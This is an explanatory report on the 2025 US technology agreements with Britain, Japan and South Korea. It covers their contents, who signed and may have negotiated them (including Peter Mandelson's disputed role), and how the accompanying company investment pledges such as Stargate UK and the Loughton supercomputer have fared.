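# Who negotiated the 2025 US Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan and Korea

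## What the three agreements say and who signed them

The Technology Prosperity Deals are three non-binding agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), quantum technology and related fields that the United States signed with Britain, Japan and South Korea in September and October 2025. President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed the British deal on 18 September at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), signed the other two for the United States. Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister of state for science and technology policy, signed the Japanese deal in Tokyo on 28 October. Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister and minister of science and ICT (information and communication technology), signed the Korean deal. The two governments held a ceremony for it in Gyeongju on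 29 October.

The British and Korean deals are memoranda of understanding (MOUs), and the Japanese deal is a memorandum of cooperation, which has the same effect. Both kinds of memorandum set out what governments intend to do, without creating legal obligations. The wording of the Technology Prosperity Deals reflects this, with "participants" who "intend to" do things, whereas treaties usually have "parties" who "shall" do them.

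### The signatories and their offices

The evidence for who signed is uneven. In the White House's published version of the British agreement, *Memorandum of Understanding*, the signature block gives a place, a date and the titles of the two governments, but no names. The names come from a White House press release, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, which reports that Trump and Starmer signed on that date. The official compilation of presidential documents matches the press release, listing the memorandum as the Office of the Federal Register's *Joint Statement Between President Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer* (2025).

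The British text names no lead office because the leaders signed for their whole governments. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI and research policy, appears only in two items on joint research. One lists the agencies that are to run the research, and the other is a plan to update DSIT's partnership with the US Department of Energy. Liz Kendall had replaced Peter Kyle as head of DSIT earlier that month.

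The Japanese deal is the best documented. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* states in its opening lines that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across Japan's ministries, acts for Japan, and that OSTP, which advises the president on science and technology, acts for the United States. The names of Onoda and Kratsios appear under the signature lines. *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025), a report for the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, includes an OSTP photograph of the two signing. McKenzie also reports that Onoda's portfolio included economic security and intellectual property strategy.

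The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* names Kratsios and Bae as the signatories of the Korean deal. The Korean press reports, which relied on an announcement the Ministry of Science and ICT made before the event, are less clear. The Korea Economic Daily's *Korea-U.S. governments sign new agreement after 10 years* lists Kratsios and Ha Jung-woo, the presidential office's senior secretary for AI, as attending the ceremony at 3:15 p.m. Financial News' *Republic of Korea and United States to Strengthen Cooperation in Emerging Technologies* (2025) lists the same two people, and neither newspaper lists Bae as attending. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. to Jointly Foster AI, Quantum, Space, and Bio* (2025), which misspells the minister's name as "Baek", reported that Bae and Kratsios would sign and that Ha and Kratsios would attend.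 Bae's signature is therefore well supported, but Bae may have signed somewhere other than at the Gyeongju ceremony.

The official American record does not settle the point. The Office of the Federal Register's *Joint Statement on a Memorandum of Understanding* is dated 29 October and carries a note that no original was available for checking the content. The consultants Heidlage and Ngiow told clients in *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments* that Trump had signed both Asian deals. The White House and the Japanese signature block both contradict this, and the consultants probably meant that officials concluded the deals during Trump's trip.

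A signature identifies who answered for a text. It does not identify who settled the wording in the talks beforehand.

### The British text

The British memorandum covers AI, civil nuclear energy, quantum technology, and a mixed group of subjects under the heading "Foundations for Frontier Innovation". It does not include the £31 billion of company investments that accompanied the deal.

The governments intend to set up joint AI research programmes between their science agencies. These include the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health in the US, and DSIT and UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, in Britain. The programmes are to build models and datasets for biotechnology, fusion energy and precision medicine (treatment fitted to the individual patient), with cancer and rare diseases among the priorities. The agencies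 may also share computing time through the two countries' public AI research facilities. NASA and the UK Space Agency are to develop AI models for space, including for missions to the Moon and Mars.

Under the AI part of the deal, the two governments also intend to promote American and British exports of the "full stack" of AI, meaning chips, data centres and models together. In the White House press release, however, Kratsios presented the deal as a way for the United States to export its own technology. Another clause provides for closer work between the two countries' AI institutes, and the Japanese and Korean deals have a similar one.

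The nuclear section contains most of the numbers. The governments intend to help the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and Environment Agency speed up licensing, with a target of two years for reviewing a reactor design and one year for licensing a site. The Environment Agency is also to issue site permits faster, but the text gives no figure for this. The governments aim to be fully independent of Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. They also plan joint use of fusion experiments and data, common regulation for fusion, and nuclear power for civilian shipping, perhaps with a shipping corridor between the two countries.

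The White House said in its press release that the deal "commits the UK" to independence from Russian fuel, which goes further than the signed text. The text applies to both countries and includes the 2028 date for independence in a list of areas that collaboration is "expected to include". The date is therefore an aim, and Britain could miss it without breaching the deal.

Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations that would take ordinary computers too long to be practical. The governments want their countries to be the first to reach "quantum advantage", the point at which such machines clearly outperform ordinary ones. They plan a joint taskforce to compare quantum hardware, software and algorithms, and a "Quantum Code Challenge" in which researchers look for algorithms with practical uses. They also plan to set up an exchange programme to encourage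 adoption in defence, health, finance and energy, test quantum sensors outside the laboratory, and prepare common technical standards.

The fourth group covers research security and 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The governments intend to share information about threats to research, such as theft and foreign interference, and help universities and companies guard against them. They also plan to research 6G together and coordinate their work in the bodies that set telecommunications standards. Two shorter items cover reliable timing signals for critical infrastructure and private investment in advanced technologies.

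### When the British deal takes effect

The British text differs most from the other two in its operating clauses. The governments state that the deal builds on the Economic Prosperity Deal (EPD), the US–UK trade agreement announced in May 2025. The EPD was an outline that the two sides still had to turn into detailed arrangements on tariffs and market access. The technology deal depends on that work, since its MOU "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the EPD, according to the White House text.

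The governments did not define "substantive progress", name anyone to judge it, or set a deadline for it. "Alongside" is also vague. It could mean that the deal starts once there has been some progress, or that it runs only while progress continues. Either government can therefore claim that the trade talks have not gone far enough, and the other has no tribunal in which to contest that claim. The United States used the condition in December 2025.

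The timetable depends on the same clause. A working group of ministers is to guide the cooperation, set priorities and oversee joint projects. The governments intend to convene it within six months of the date the MOU becomes operative; six months from signature would be 18 March 2026. A formal review of progress is due within twelve months of the operative date and every year after that. Until the MOU is operative, neither the working group's first meeting nor the first review has a deadline.

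The remaining clauses are more conventional:

- The MOU creates no legally binding obligations and leaves existing agreements between the two countries as they were.
- It commits neither government to spend money, so each joint programme needs funding from elsewhere.
- The governments may change it by a written decision of both.
- Either may end it by written notice. The two are then expected to agree on an end date, and if they cannot, the deal ends 180 days after delivery of the notice.

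The 180 days are thus a fallback. The two governments could agree to stop sooner.

### The Japanese and Korean texts

Much of the Japanese memorandum repeats the British one word for word. Both open with the hope of ushering in "the next Golden Age of Innovation", and the 180-day clause is nearly identical. Only the United States signed both, so the shared passages probably began in an American draft, though the matching wording doesn't prove this. The differences between the texts are therefore better evidence of what each pair of governments wanted.

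The Japanese deal does not cover nuclear fission, which takes up a large part of the British one. In a paragraph on fusion, the governments say they intend to work together on magnets, fuel systems and materials, and at JT-60SA, a large Japanese experimental device that confines hot gas with magnetic fields. Another paragraph covers drug supply chains, which are not in the British text, and includes the contract companies that do research and manufacturing for drug makers. On space, the Cabinet Office of Japan text goes beyond AI models to the International Space Station, NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon, and the clearing of debris from orbit.

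The telecommunications part of Japan's deal is more detailed than Britain's. It includes submarine cables in the Indo-Pacific and Open RAN, which lets mobile network operators combine equipment from different manufacturers. As in the British deal, Japan and the United States intend to promote exports of both countries' AI technology. They add "rigorous enforcement" of existing protection measures for sensitive technologies, a subject the AI part of the British text leaves out.

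Heidlage and Ngiow found the Korean memorandum nearly identical to the Japanese one in structure and scope. By their account, only the Japanese text covers fusion and Open RAN, and only the Korean one explicitly mentions advanced manufacturing. McKenzie noted that the Korean memorandum also includes basic research, science education for children, a ride for a small Korean satellite on the Artemis II lunar mission, and a Korean positioning system compatible with GPS. No published account of the Korean deal lists nuclear fission among its subjects. The United States and Korea already had a separate nuclear agreement from 2015.

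Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU* (2025) gives the most specific account of the Korean operating clauses. It says the MOU is not legally binding, takes effect on the date of the last signature, and can end by mutual decision or written notice. The site labels the article as AI-assisted, so it would be weak support alone. But McKenzie and Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* also describe the deal as non-binding, and the starting date matches the rule in the Japanese text.

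| | British deal | Japanese deal | Korean deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and place | 18 September 2025, Chequers | 28 October 2025, Tokyo | 29 October 2025, Gyeongju |
| Signatories | Trump and Starmer | Kratsios and Onoda | Kratsios and Bae |
| Shared subjects | AI, quantum, research security, 6G | AI, quantum, research security, 6G | AI, quantum, research security, 6G |
| Nuclear fission | Yes | No | None reported |
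| Fusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Space | AI models for space | Yes | Yes |
| Drug supply chains | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI exports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |
| Money | None committed | None committed | None committed |
| Start | Alongside substantive progress on the EPD | When both have signed | On the last signature |
| Trade condition | Yes | No | None reported |

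Trade bargaining also surrounded the Asian deals. Heidlage and Ngiow note that during the same trip Washington confirmed Japanese plans to invest up to $550 billion in the United States and a Korean pledge of $350 billion. The White House presented the Korean visit largely as a series of sales, and its *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists first Korean Air's purchase of 103 Boeing aircraft for $36.2 billion. Yet the Japanese memorandum has no clause that makes it wait for a trade agreement, and the Korean deal takes effect on the last signature, which leaves no obvious room for such a clause.

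The Korean deal does touch on trade in another way, through a promise to reduce "operational burdens" on technology companies and digital platforms, especially barriers affecting where and how companies host data. Such rules are non-tariff barriers, meaning rules other than customs duties that make it harder for foreign firms to sell. The White House put this promise first in its summary. Korean newspaper reports based on their own ministry's announcement omit it and focus on joint exports, research and exchanges of scientists. The two governments were evidently presenting the same document to different audiences.

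### How people received the Asian deals

Cole Donovan of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had worked on international science at OSTP and the State Department. Donovan told McKenzie that the deals do not bind the countries that signed them, so they are not international agreements in the formal legal sense. They resembled the statements on quantum cooperation that officials had drawn up under the first Trump administration and under President Joe Biden. Donovan thought the deals could lead to significant work if the governments backed them, but that new projects might have to go through proposal and review on both sides, which could take years.

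Japan and Korea also had older science agreements with the United States, which the new deals leave in place. Washington and Seoul had renewed theirs for ten years in 2023. The agreement with Japan had received only an 18-month extension in July 2024 and was close to expiring. Donovan read the new memorandum as a sign that the two governments meant to extend it. McKenzie noted that earlier in 2025 the State Department had abolished its Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, which used to negotiate and oversee such agreements.

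In a speech in Tokyo on the day of the Japanese signing, OSTP director Kratsios rejected "global governance of AI innovation" and presented bilateral agreements as the foundation for shared security and prosperity. Heidlage and Ngiow, by contrast, considered promoting AI exports the administration's core objective. They thought the deals would also bring Japanese and Korean industrial spending closer to American aims regarding China.

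The reception was warmer in South Korea. The Korea Economic Daily called the deal the first new agreement of its kind in ten years, after a science agreement in 1992, the nuclear agreement in 2015 and a space agreement in 2016. That comparison treats the deal, a non-binding memorandum, as more formal than Donovan does. Ha said that cooperation on AI research and exports would help South Korea become one of the world's top three AI powers. Financial News reported that Bae linked the deal to earlier memoranda with the investment firm BlackRock and the AI company OpenAI, and expected scientific exchanges and investment between the two countries to grow.

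Koreans also hoped the agreement would ease the effects of a US Department of Energy decision. Earlier in 2025 the department had put South Korea on its list of "sensitive" countries, whose researchers face extra checks before they can work with its laboratories. The Asia Business Daily reported that the promised support for basic research and exchanges of personnel appeared to have eased much of the concern about the listing. Neither the White House summary nor the Korean ministry's announcement, as newspapers reported it, promises to take South Korea off the list, and a memorandum between OSTP and a Korean ministry would not by itself change the Energy Department's rules.

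Shortly before the Gyeongju summit, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had urged South Korea and Japan to do more scientific work with China's region. The same newspaper took this as a sign of unease about cooperation centred on the United States.

South Korea and the United States chose their existing Joint Committee on Science and Technology, which Bae and Kratsios head, to carry out the memorandum, and planned a meeting in Washington in 2026. Bae and Kratsios met in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, during an international AI summit, and the two countries then launched a working group, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Korea-U.S. Technology Prosperity MOU Implementation Working Group* (2026). MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026) reports that the Korean science ministry and the US State Department are to coordinate the group.

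## What meeting notices and disclosed emails show about who negotiated

The best evidence of who negotiated any of the three deals is a British government notice about a meeting in Washington, ten days before Trump and Starmer signed the British deal. MLex's *UK, US officials meet to discuss AI, tech and trade* (2025), a summary of the notice dated 8 September, says that Peter Kyle was meeting Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan, the senior AI adviser at the White House, to discuss the "AI pillar" of the technology partnership.

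Negotiating, in this section, means working on terms with the other government. A person who argues for a deal in speeches, or in advice to their own prime minister, is promoting it, and can do so without ever seeing a draft. For the British deal, the evidence supports these roles:

| Person | Post in September 2025 | Role the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Kratsios | Director of OSTP | Held talks on the AI part |
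| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House adviser on AI | Held talks on the AI part |
| Peter Kyle | Technology secretary, then business secretary from 5 September | Held talks on the AI part |
| Liz Kendall | Technology secretary from 5 September | Minister responsible at signature; no known part in the talks |
| Peter Mandelson | Ambassador to Washington until 11 September | Promoted the deal and wrote to Starmer about it; probably helped prepare it |
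| Patrick Vallance | Science minister | In regular contact with Mandelson; no documented part in the talks |
| Varun Chandra | Starmer's business and investment adviser | Negotiated the earlier trade deal; no documented part in this one |

### The American side

Kratsios is the most likely to have led for the United States. He met Kyle shortly before the signing and spoke for the deal in the White House press release. Six weeks later he signed the Japanese and Korean deals. If the wording that the British and Japanese texts share came from an American draft, his office probably kept that draft. The only evidence for Krishnan's role is the Washington meeting.

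The short MLex summary describes an upcoming meeting. It does not say what the three men agreed, or whether they worked from a draft. The word "pillar" suggests that officials had divided the partnership into parts and that AI was only one of them, so Kratsios and Krishnan may have had little to do with the long section on nuclear energy.

The US Department of Energy is the most likely source of American advice on that section. The deal gives the department its own tasks, so someone there probably approved the passages that concern it. The published accounts do not name that person.

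The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, issued a joint statement on telecoms with DSIT. The two bodies therefore had a working relationship in a field that the deal covers. It is plausible that NTIA contributed to the passages on 6G, but the joint statement is separate from the deal and does not prove it.

### Kyle, Kendall and the September reshuffle

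Kyle ran DSIT, the ministry responsible for AI, while officials were preparing the deal. In a cabinet reshuffle on Friday 5 September, Starmer moved him to the Department for Business and Trade and gave DSIT to Liz Kendall. Kyle went to the Washington talks days later as business secretary, and was due to fly on to Beijing to discuss trade.

Emails in the Mandelson files help explain why Kyle still went. The files are the papers on Peter Mandelson's appointment and service as ambassador, which the House of Commons ordered the government in February 2026 to produce. The government published a first volume on 11 March and a second on 1 June. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, published both the second part of the June volume, *Part of a Return to an Address* (2026), and the third part, which contains the emails about Kyle.

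On 4 September, the day before the reshuffle, Mandelson wrote to Starmer's communications staff about publicity for a speech. He mentioned "Peter's incoming visit to finalize next week", but gave no surname and did not say what the visit would finalise. Mandelson signed the email himself, so he presumably meant another Peter, and Peter Kyle held talks in Washington the following week. The trip was therefore probably planned while Kyle still ran DSIT.

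Mandelson also emailed Kyle on 7 September. The email ends with a note from Mungo Woodifield, who was in charge of trade and global issues at the Washington embassy. The timing suggests the embassy was briefing Kyle for the talks.

Kyle also had a practical reason to go as business secretary, because the technology deal depended on progress with the Economic Prosperity Deal (EPD) and he was now responsible for trade.

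Kendall had been at DSIT for thirteen days when Trump and Starmer signed. The contents lists for the second and third parts of the files show only one exchange between her and Mandelson, a set of WhatsApp messages from December 2024, just after Starmer named him ambassador. Other people had largely prepared the deal before she arrived, though she may have approved late changes to the text.

### Mandelson's campaign for a technology partnership

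Mandelson began arguing publicly for a technology partnership within weeks of the trade deal. In a lecture on 27 May 2025 at the Atlantic Council, a policy institute in Washington, he said that technology should be the centre of the next stage in relations between the two countries. He said AI should be "the spearpoint of that collaboration", according to the Cabinet Office's published text of the lecture.

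By July Mandelson was planning a second lecture, for the Ditchley Foundation, which holds conferences on transatlantic relations. The pensions minister, Torsten Bell, asked how he had found the time. Mandelson replied that the lecture came just before Trump's state visit to Britain. He later told Starmer's communications staff that he had written it as "an intervention that frames the state visit".

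The Cabinet Office published drafts of that lecture from 2 and 6 September. In both, Mandelson called a "full spectrum" technology partnership his "foremost priority as British Ambassador". He compared its importance to that of the Mutual Defence Agreement, the 1958 treaty under which Britain and the United States share nuclear weapons technology. He wanted the two countries to:

- secure their supply chains for critical technologies and materials;
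- build more nuclear power to supply AI;
- cut the rules that slow down digital infrastructure;
- train people through joint programmes and shared facilities.

Some of this resembles the signed deal, especially the emphasis on nuclear power, but the resemblance is too general to show that Mandelson worked on the text. An ambassador preparing for a state visit would have known the main subjects of the agreement the two leaders were going to sign.

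His letter to Starmer of 21 August, headed "The State Visit: Technology Partnership", is potentially much better evidence, but the government replaced everything between the greeting and the end with asterisks. These mean that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee agreed to the redaction, on grounds of national security or international relations. The letter proves that Mandelson was writing to the prime minister about the partnership four weeks before the signing. He could have been reporting on talks, proposing terms or only planning the ceremony.

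Starmer dismissed Mandelson on 11 September. Byline Times' *My Personal Pride and Joy* reports that he did so because emails were published in which Mandelson supported the financier Jeffrey Epstein after Epstein's conviction for a sexual offence. In a farewell email to embassy staff that day, Mandelson called the new technology partnership "my personal pride and joy". Trump and Starmer signed the partnership a week later.

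The view that Mandelson negotiated the deal rests mainly on his farewell email. Foxglove's *UK Government must disclose Mandelson’s role in UK-US tech deal* (2026), a press release from a British non-profit that campaigns on technology, says the email suggests he "played a key role in negotiating" the deal. That is a reasonable suspicion, but people also take pride in things they have only championed, and Mandelson had reason to claim as much credit as he could because he was writing to his own staff on the day he lost his job.

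### A comparison with the trade deal

The same files contain much more detail on the EPD talks. In April 2025, Starmer's private secretary for foreign affairs, Ailsa Terry, passed on his instructions to a named group of officials and reminded them not to forward emails about the trade deal without permission. Chandra wrote that he was with two colleagues and would brief the embassy when he landed. In early May, Starmer approved advice from Jonathan Black, a deputy national security adviser, and a few days later Chandra sent Downing Street an update on the deal.

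Mandelson joined these exchanges late. On 28 March he told Bell that a trade deal was possible, but that he was "not included in the team". A month later he was on Terry's list and urging London to move faster. After the two governments announced the deal on 8 May, Black thanked Mandelson, Woodifield and their embassy colleagues for supporting it.

Even after heavy redaction, these emails show how a negotiation appears in the files, with a restricted list of officials, draft terms and decisions by the prime minister. The documents that clearly concern the technology deal are speeches, a blacked-out letter and messages about publicity. They show that Mandelson was the deal's leading British advocate. He probably also helped to prepare it, since his embassy was handling Kyle's visit, but the documents do not show him bargaining over terms.

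### Vallance, Chandra and the officials

Patrick Vallance, the science minister, appears more often than Kyle in the contents lists. The second part of the files has six entries, dated between 15 May and 15 August 2025, on Mandelson's dealings with Vallance or his office. They include two records of a meeting on 3 July and a paper written for Vallance in August. Vallance worked at DSIT under Kyle, and his responsibilities covered much of what the deal contains. He could plausibly have had a larger role than the public record shows, but the entries list only names and dates, not subjects.

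The evidence that Chandra negotiated the technology deal is weaker. On 29 August, three weeks before the signing, Mandelson invited him and Woodifield to a meeting, and Chandra accepted. But the two governments were still working out the details of the trade deal, which was Chandra's main business with Washington, so the meeting may have been about that.

Two other officials may have worked on the partnership. Emran Mian, then a director general at DSIT, exchanged emails with Mandelson on 1 June. Five days later Stephanie Ashmore, who ran the Foreign Office's science and technology network in the Americas, wrote to Woodifield and others. Officials in posts like theirs prepare such deals, which is a reason to look further into their roles but not evidence that they negotiated.

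### What the files leave out

The government designed its search to answer questions about Mandelson, not the technology deal. Departments looked for his direct messages with ministers, senior political advisers, permanent secretaries (the civil servants who head departments) and directors general, the rank just below. They also looked for minutes of his meetings with these people. The search did not cover his exchanges with American officials such as Kratsios, or emails among DSIT staff that did not involve him.

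The Cabinet Office also excluded diplomatic telegrams, briefing papers and notes sent to wide distribution lists. An embassy would normally report on negotiations in these documents. In the papers it published, the Cabinet Office replaced the names of junior civil servants with initials for their rank, so the files would not identify any junior official who drafted the British text.

On 31 March 2026, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary wrote to Mandelson's solicitors to ask for any relevant information on his personal phone. Mandelson declined, and the government says it has no further means of searching the phone. Many of his WhatsApp messages survive because ministers and officials had to search their own devices, including personal ones. That search would not have recovered messages he exchanged only with Americans, company executives or others it did not cover.

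The government is also withholding papers whose publication could harm a Metropolitan Police investigation. Simon Hoare, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons committee on public administration, has reviewed them in private. The government plans to publish them when the investigation ends, or sooner if the police agree. It has not said whether any of the papers relate to the technology deal.

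### The complaint about Global Counsel

Foxglove's main concern was a conflict of interest. Mandelson had co-founded Global Counsel, a lobbying firm, and still held a stake in it in February 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Foxglove cites. The firm's entry in the lobbying register for July to September 2024 lists OpenAI and the data analytics firm Palantir, both American technology companies, as clients. Officials drew up a "due diligence checklist" on Mandelson in December 2024. It names nine of the firm's prominent clients, including TikTok, Shell and JP Morgan, but not Palantir or OpenAI.

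Foxglove asked the government to explain what part Mandelson had played in the deal and how it had managed the conflict. Neither Foxglove's press release nor the Byline Times article includes a reply from the government or Mandelson. When the Cabinet Office published the June volume, it acknowledged public interest in Global Counsel and Palantir and explained how it had redacted references to them, but this did not answer Foxglove's questions.

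The complaint is strongest on Mandelson's stake in Global Counsel. Byline Times quotes official advice, given before his appointment, that his role and interest in the firm "would have to cease" if he became ambassador. He had left the board in 2024 but kept his shares. When the firm collapsed in February 2026, it said it had finally disposed of them.

It is harder to show that the stake affected the deal. The register entry dates from before Mandelson became ambassador, so it does not establish that OpenAI was still a client in 2025. Byline Times says Palantir was still a client then, and reports two emails that give conflicting evidence of his influence. In July, Mandelson asked Starmer's aides whether the prime minister would like to meet Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir. In late August, as officials discussed a possible Palantir announcement for the state visit, he wrote: "I am reluctant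 to intervene on Palantir." He did not explain why in the email. The reason could have been the conflict of interest, or simply that the Ministry of Defence was in charge.

Mandelson's farewell email names the technology partnership as the achievement he was proud of. Byline Times also presents Palantir's £750 million defence contract as that achievement, but the email does not name Palantir. If a former client did benefit, it was more likely through the company investments announced alongside the deal than through the memorandum's wording.

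### Preparations with Japan and South Korea

Public accounts of the two Asian deals name the signatories and some of the guests, but none of the officials who negotiated the texts. Kratsios visited South Korea in August 2025 for a meeting of digital ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). He could have discussed a bilateral deal during the visit, almost three months before the Gyeongju ceremony, but his attendance does not show that he did.

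Onoda joined Japan's cabinet on 21 October 2025, when Sanae Takaichi became prime minister, and signed the memorandum a week later. Like Kendall, she would have had little time to shape it. Officials in Japan's Cabinet Office and their counterparts at OSTP probably did most of the work.

South Korea's science ministry is the obvious place to look for the Korean negotiators. Its minister, Bae, or the presidential adviser on AI, Ha, could have directed the talks, but signing a deal or attending its ceremony does not show who negotiated it.

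## The company investments announced with the British agreement

The £31 billion of investment that British ministers announced with the technology deal is the total that companies promised. The figure comes from *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, a UK Government press release published on 16 September 2025, two days before the signing. The memorandum does not include the figure and commits no money.

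### How the total adds up

The release gives amounts for seven companies, which together come to about £31.4 billion:

| Company | £ billion | What the money is for | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 22 | AI infrastructure and running costs, 2025–2028 | Two data centres nearly complete; left the Loughton project in October |
| Google | 5 | Buildings, research and engineering over two years | One data centre opened in 2025; the rest unconfirmed |
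| CoreWeave | 1.5 | Data centres, including one in Scotland | Unconfirmed |
| Salesforce | 1.4 | Its British business, through 2030 | Unconfirmed |
| AI Pathfinder | 1 | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire | Unconfirmed |
| BlackRock | 0.5 | Data centres, including an expansion west of London | Unconfirmed |
| Scale AI | 0.04 | Its London headquarters and staff, over two years | Unconfirmed |

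The unconfirmed pledges may well be on schedule.

Microsoft accounts for about 70% of the £31.4 billion total. It announced $30 billion, half for capital spending and half for running its British business, including its existing workforce of 6,000. Microsoft would probably have spent much of the second half without any deal between governments. Counting only Microsoft's capital spending reduces the total to about £20 billion.

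Some of the other money was not new either. Google's data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire was opening when the company made its pledge, so Google must have planned it long before September 2025. Salesforce was extending a programme it had begun in 2023. The release credits the £31 billion to "American tech firms" but also describes AI Pathfinder as UK-based.

Larger totals circulated partly because the release mentions sums that are not included in the £31 billion. Amazon had pledged £8 billion earlier in 2025, Oracle reaffirmed a commitment of $5 billion, and the investment firm Blackstone projected £10 billion for a data-centre campus in Northumberland. Ministers said the new pledges built on £44 billion of earlier technology investment under the Labour government. Adding that to the £31 billion gives £75 billion, which probably already includes Amazon's pledge.

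TechRadar made a different mistake in its headline, *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*, which attributes the whole total to one project. The release gives no amount for Stargate UK.

Palantir announced a £1.5 billion investment in the same week as the agreement, but it is not on the list. Questions about Mandelson's ties to Palantir therefore concern a separate investment.

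### Stargate UK and the North East

Stargate UK was a partnership between OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out their computing power. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI promised less than the publicity suggested. It said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time, meaning it would consider paying Nscale to use them. It planned to use the chips for work where jurisdiction matters, such as public services, finance and national security.

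The main site was Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, in a new North East AI Growth Zone. The government offers data-centre developers in such zones help with planning and power. Ministers said this one could create more than 5,000 jobs and promoted a figure of £30 billion in possible investment. AInauten's *OpenAI’s apparent failure to visit key site raises questions over UK investment*, a summary of a Guardian investigation, attributes £10 billion of that to Blackstone, for a separate data centre. The other £20 billion was an estimate of what the site would need, and no company had committed it.

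On 9 April 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing Stargate UK, without giving a date for resuming it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would continue to explore the project and go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. OpenAI's statement did not mention Washington's suspension of the technology deal four months earlier. OpenAI had only said it would explore buying capacity, so the pause did not break a published commitment.

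Accounts differ on what OpenAI meant by regulation. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* says the company was concerned about copyright in particular, on which the British government had recently changed its position. TechRadar notes that OpenAI gave no specifics and mentions copyright only as a possible concern. The statement Bloomberg quotes does not mention copyright, so TechRadar's reading is safer.

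The energy complaint is easier to support. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) puts British industrial electricity prices at roughly four times those in the United States, Finland, Norway and Sweden. But OpenAI would have known in September 2025 that British power was expensive. Prices had risen further by April, and Bloomberg reported that the company was also cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing. The price rise and the spending cuts probably both contributed to the decision.

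By July 2026 nobody had applied for planning permission or started building for Stargate UK at Cobalt Park, The Next Web reported. The Guardian had requested records of contacts with local authorities under freedom of information law. *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a fuller account of the findings. The records showed no meeting between North Tyneside's authorities and either OpenAI or Nscale. Nvidia contacted the regional authority only in February 2026, five months after the announcement.

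Nscale replied that its chief commercial officer had visited North Tyneside, and OpenAI repeated its April statement. The records are weak evidence that OpenAI never saw the site, because a company can visit a business park without telling the council, but they are better evidence that the partners had done little local preparation.

In the same investigation, people familiar with the preparations told the Guardian that the British government had hurriedly asked Nscale and OpenAI to agree on a project at Cobalt Park before Trump's visit. One said the government needed something big to announce. These sources are anonymous, and some may have wanted to shift the blame for a failed project. If they are right, British officials brokered Stargate UK, and the American side did not win it in the talks on the memorandum.

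### The Loughton supercomputer

The release promised that Microsoft and Nscale would build Britain's largest AI supercomputer, at Loughton in Essex. Nscale was to build the data centre and Microsoft was to rent it. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, describes a plan for 23,040 Nvidia chips by the first quarter of 2027, with 50 megawatts of capacity at first and room for 90. The project ran into trouble well before Microsoft left:

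- In March 2026 a Guardian reporter found a working scaffolding yard on the site and no sign of construction. Nscale had said it had bought the land, but The Next Web reports that land records still showed another owner.
- By April the opening had slipped from 2026 to the second quarter of 2027. Nscale said the delay would let it use newer chips, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*.
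- By July Nscale had planning permission and an agreement for a 90-megawatt grid connection, but the power would arrive too late for a 2027 opening. The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on* reported that the company was looking into generating electricity on the site.
- On 18 October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had ended its agreement for Loughton. Microsoft confirmed this the next day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026).

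The Telegraph gave no reason for the withdrawal but reported that grid officials had told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s. Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said its other contracts were unaffected, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft pulls out of UK data center deal with Nscale, Telegraph reports* (2026). Nscale says it is still committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power.

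Nscale has also had problems outside Britain. *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale's main Norwegian site was six months late, with only 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts running. The missing power at Loughton is a more likely reason for Microsoft's reported exit than lost patience with Nscale, because Microsoft kept its other contracts with the company and had signed a letter of intent for a campus in West Virginia.

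Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton does not cancel its $30 billion pledge. In an article written before the withdrawal, Microsoft said it was close to finishing data centres in Acton, west London, and Newport, south Wales. Neither Microsoft nor the government said in its announcement how much of the $15 billion in capital spending was meant for Loughton, so it is unclear how much, if anything, to subtract from the total.

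### Nvidia's chips and the other pledges

The release also said that Nvidia would work with other companies to install 120,000 advanced chips in Britain, its largest rollout in Europe. Up to 60,000 were to come through Nscale. Nscale's share included the 23,040 planned for Loughton and the 31,000 that Stargate UK might eventually have used. The trouble at these two projects puts up to about 54,000 chips, or 45% of the national total, in doubt.

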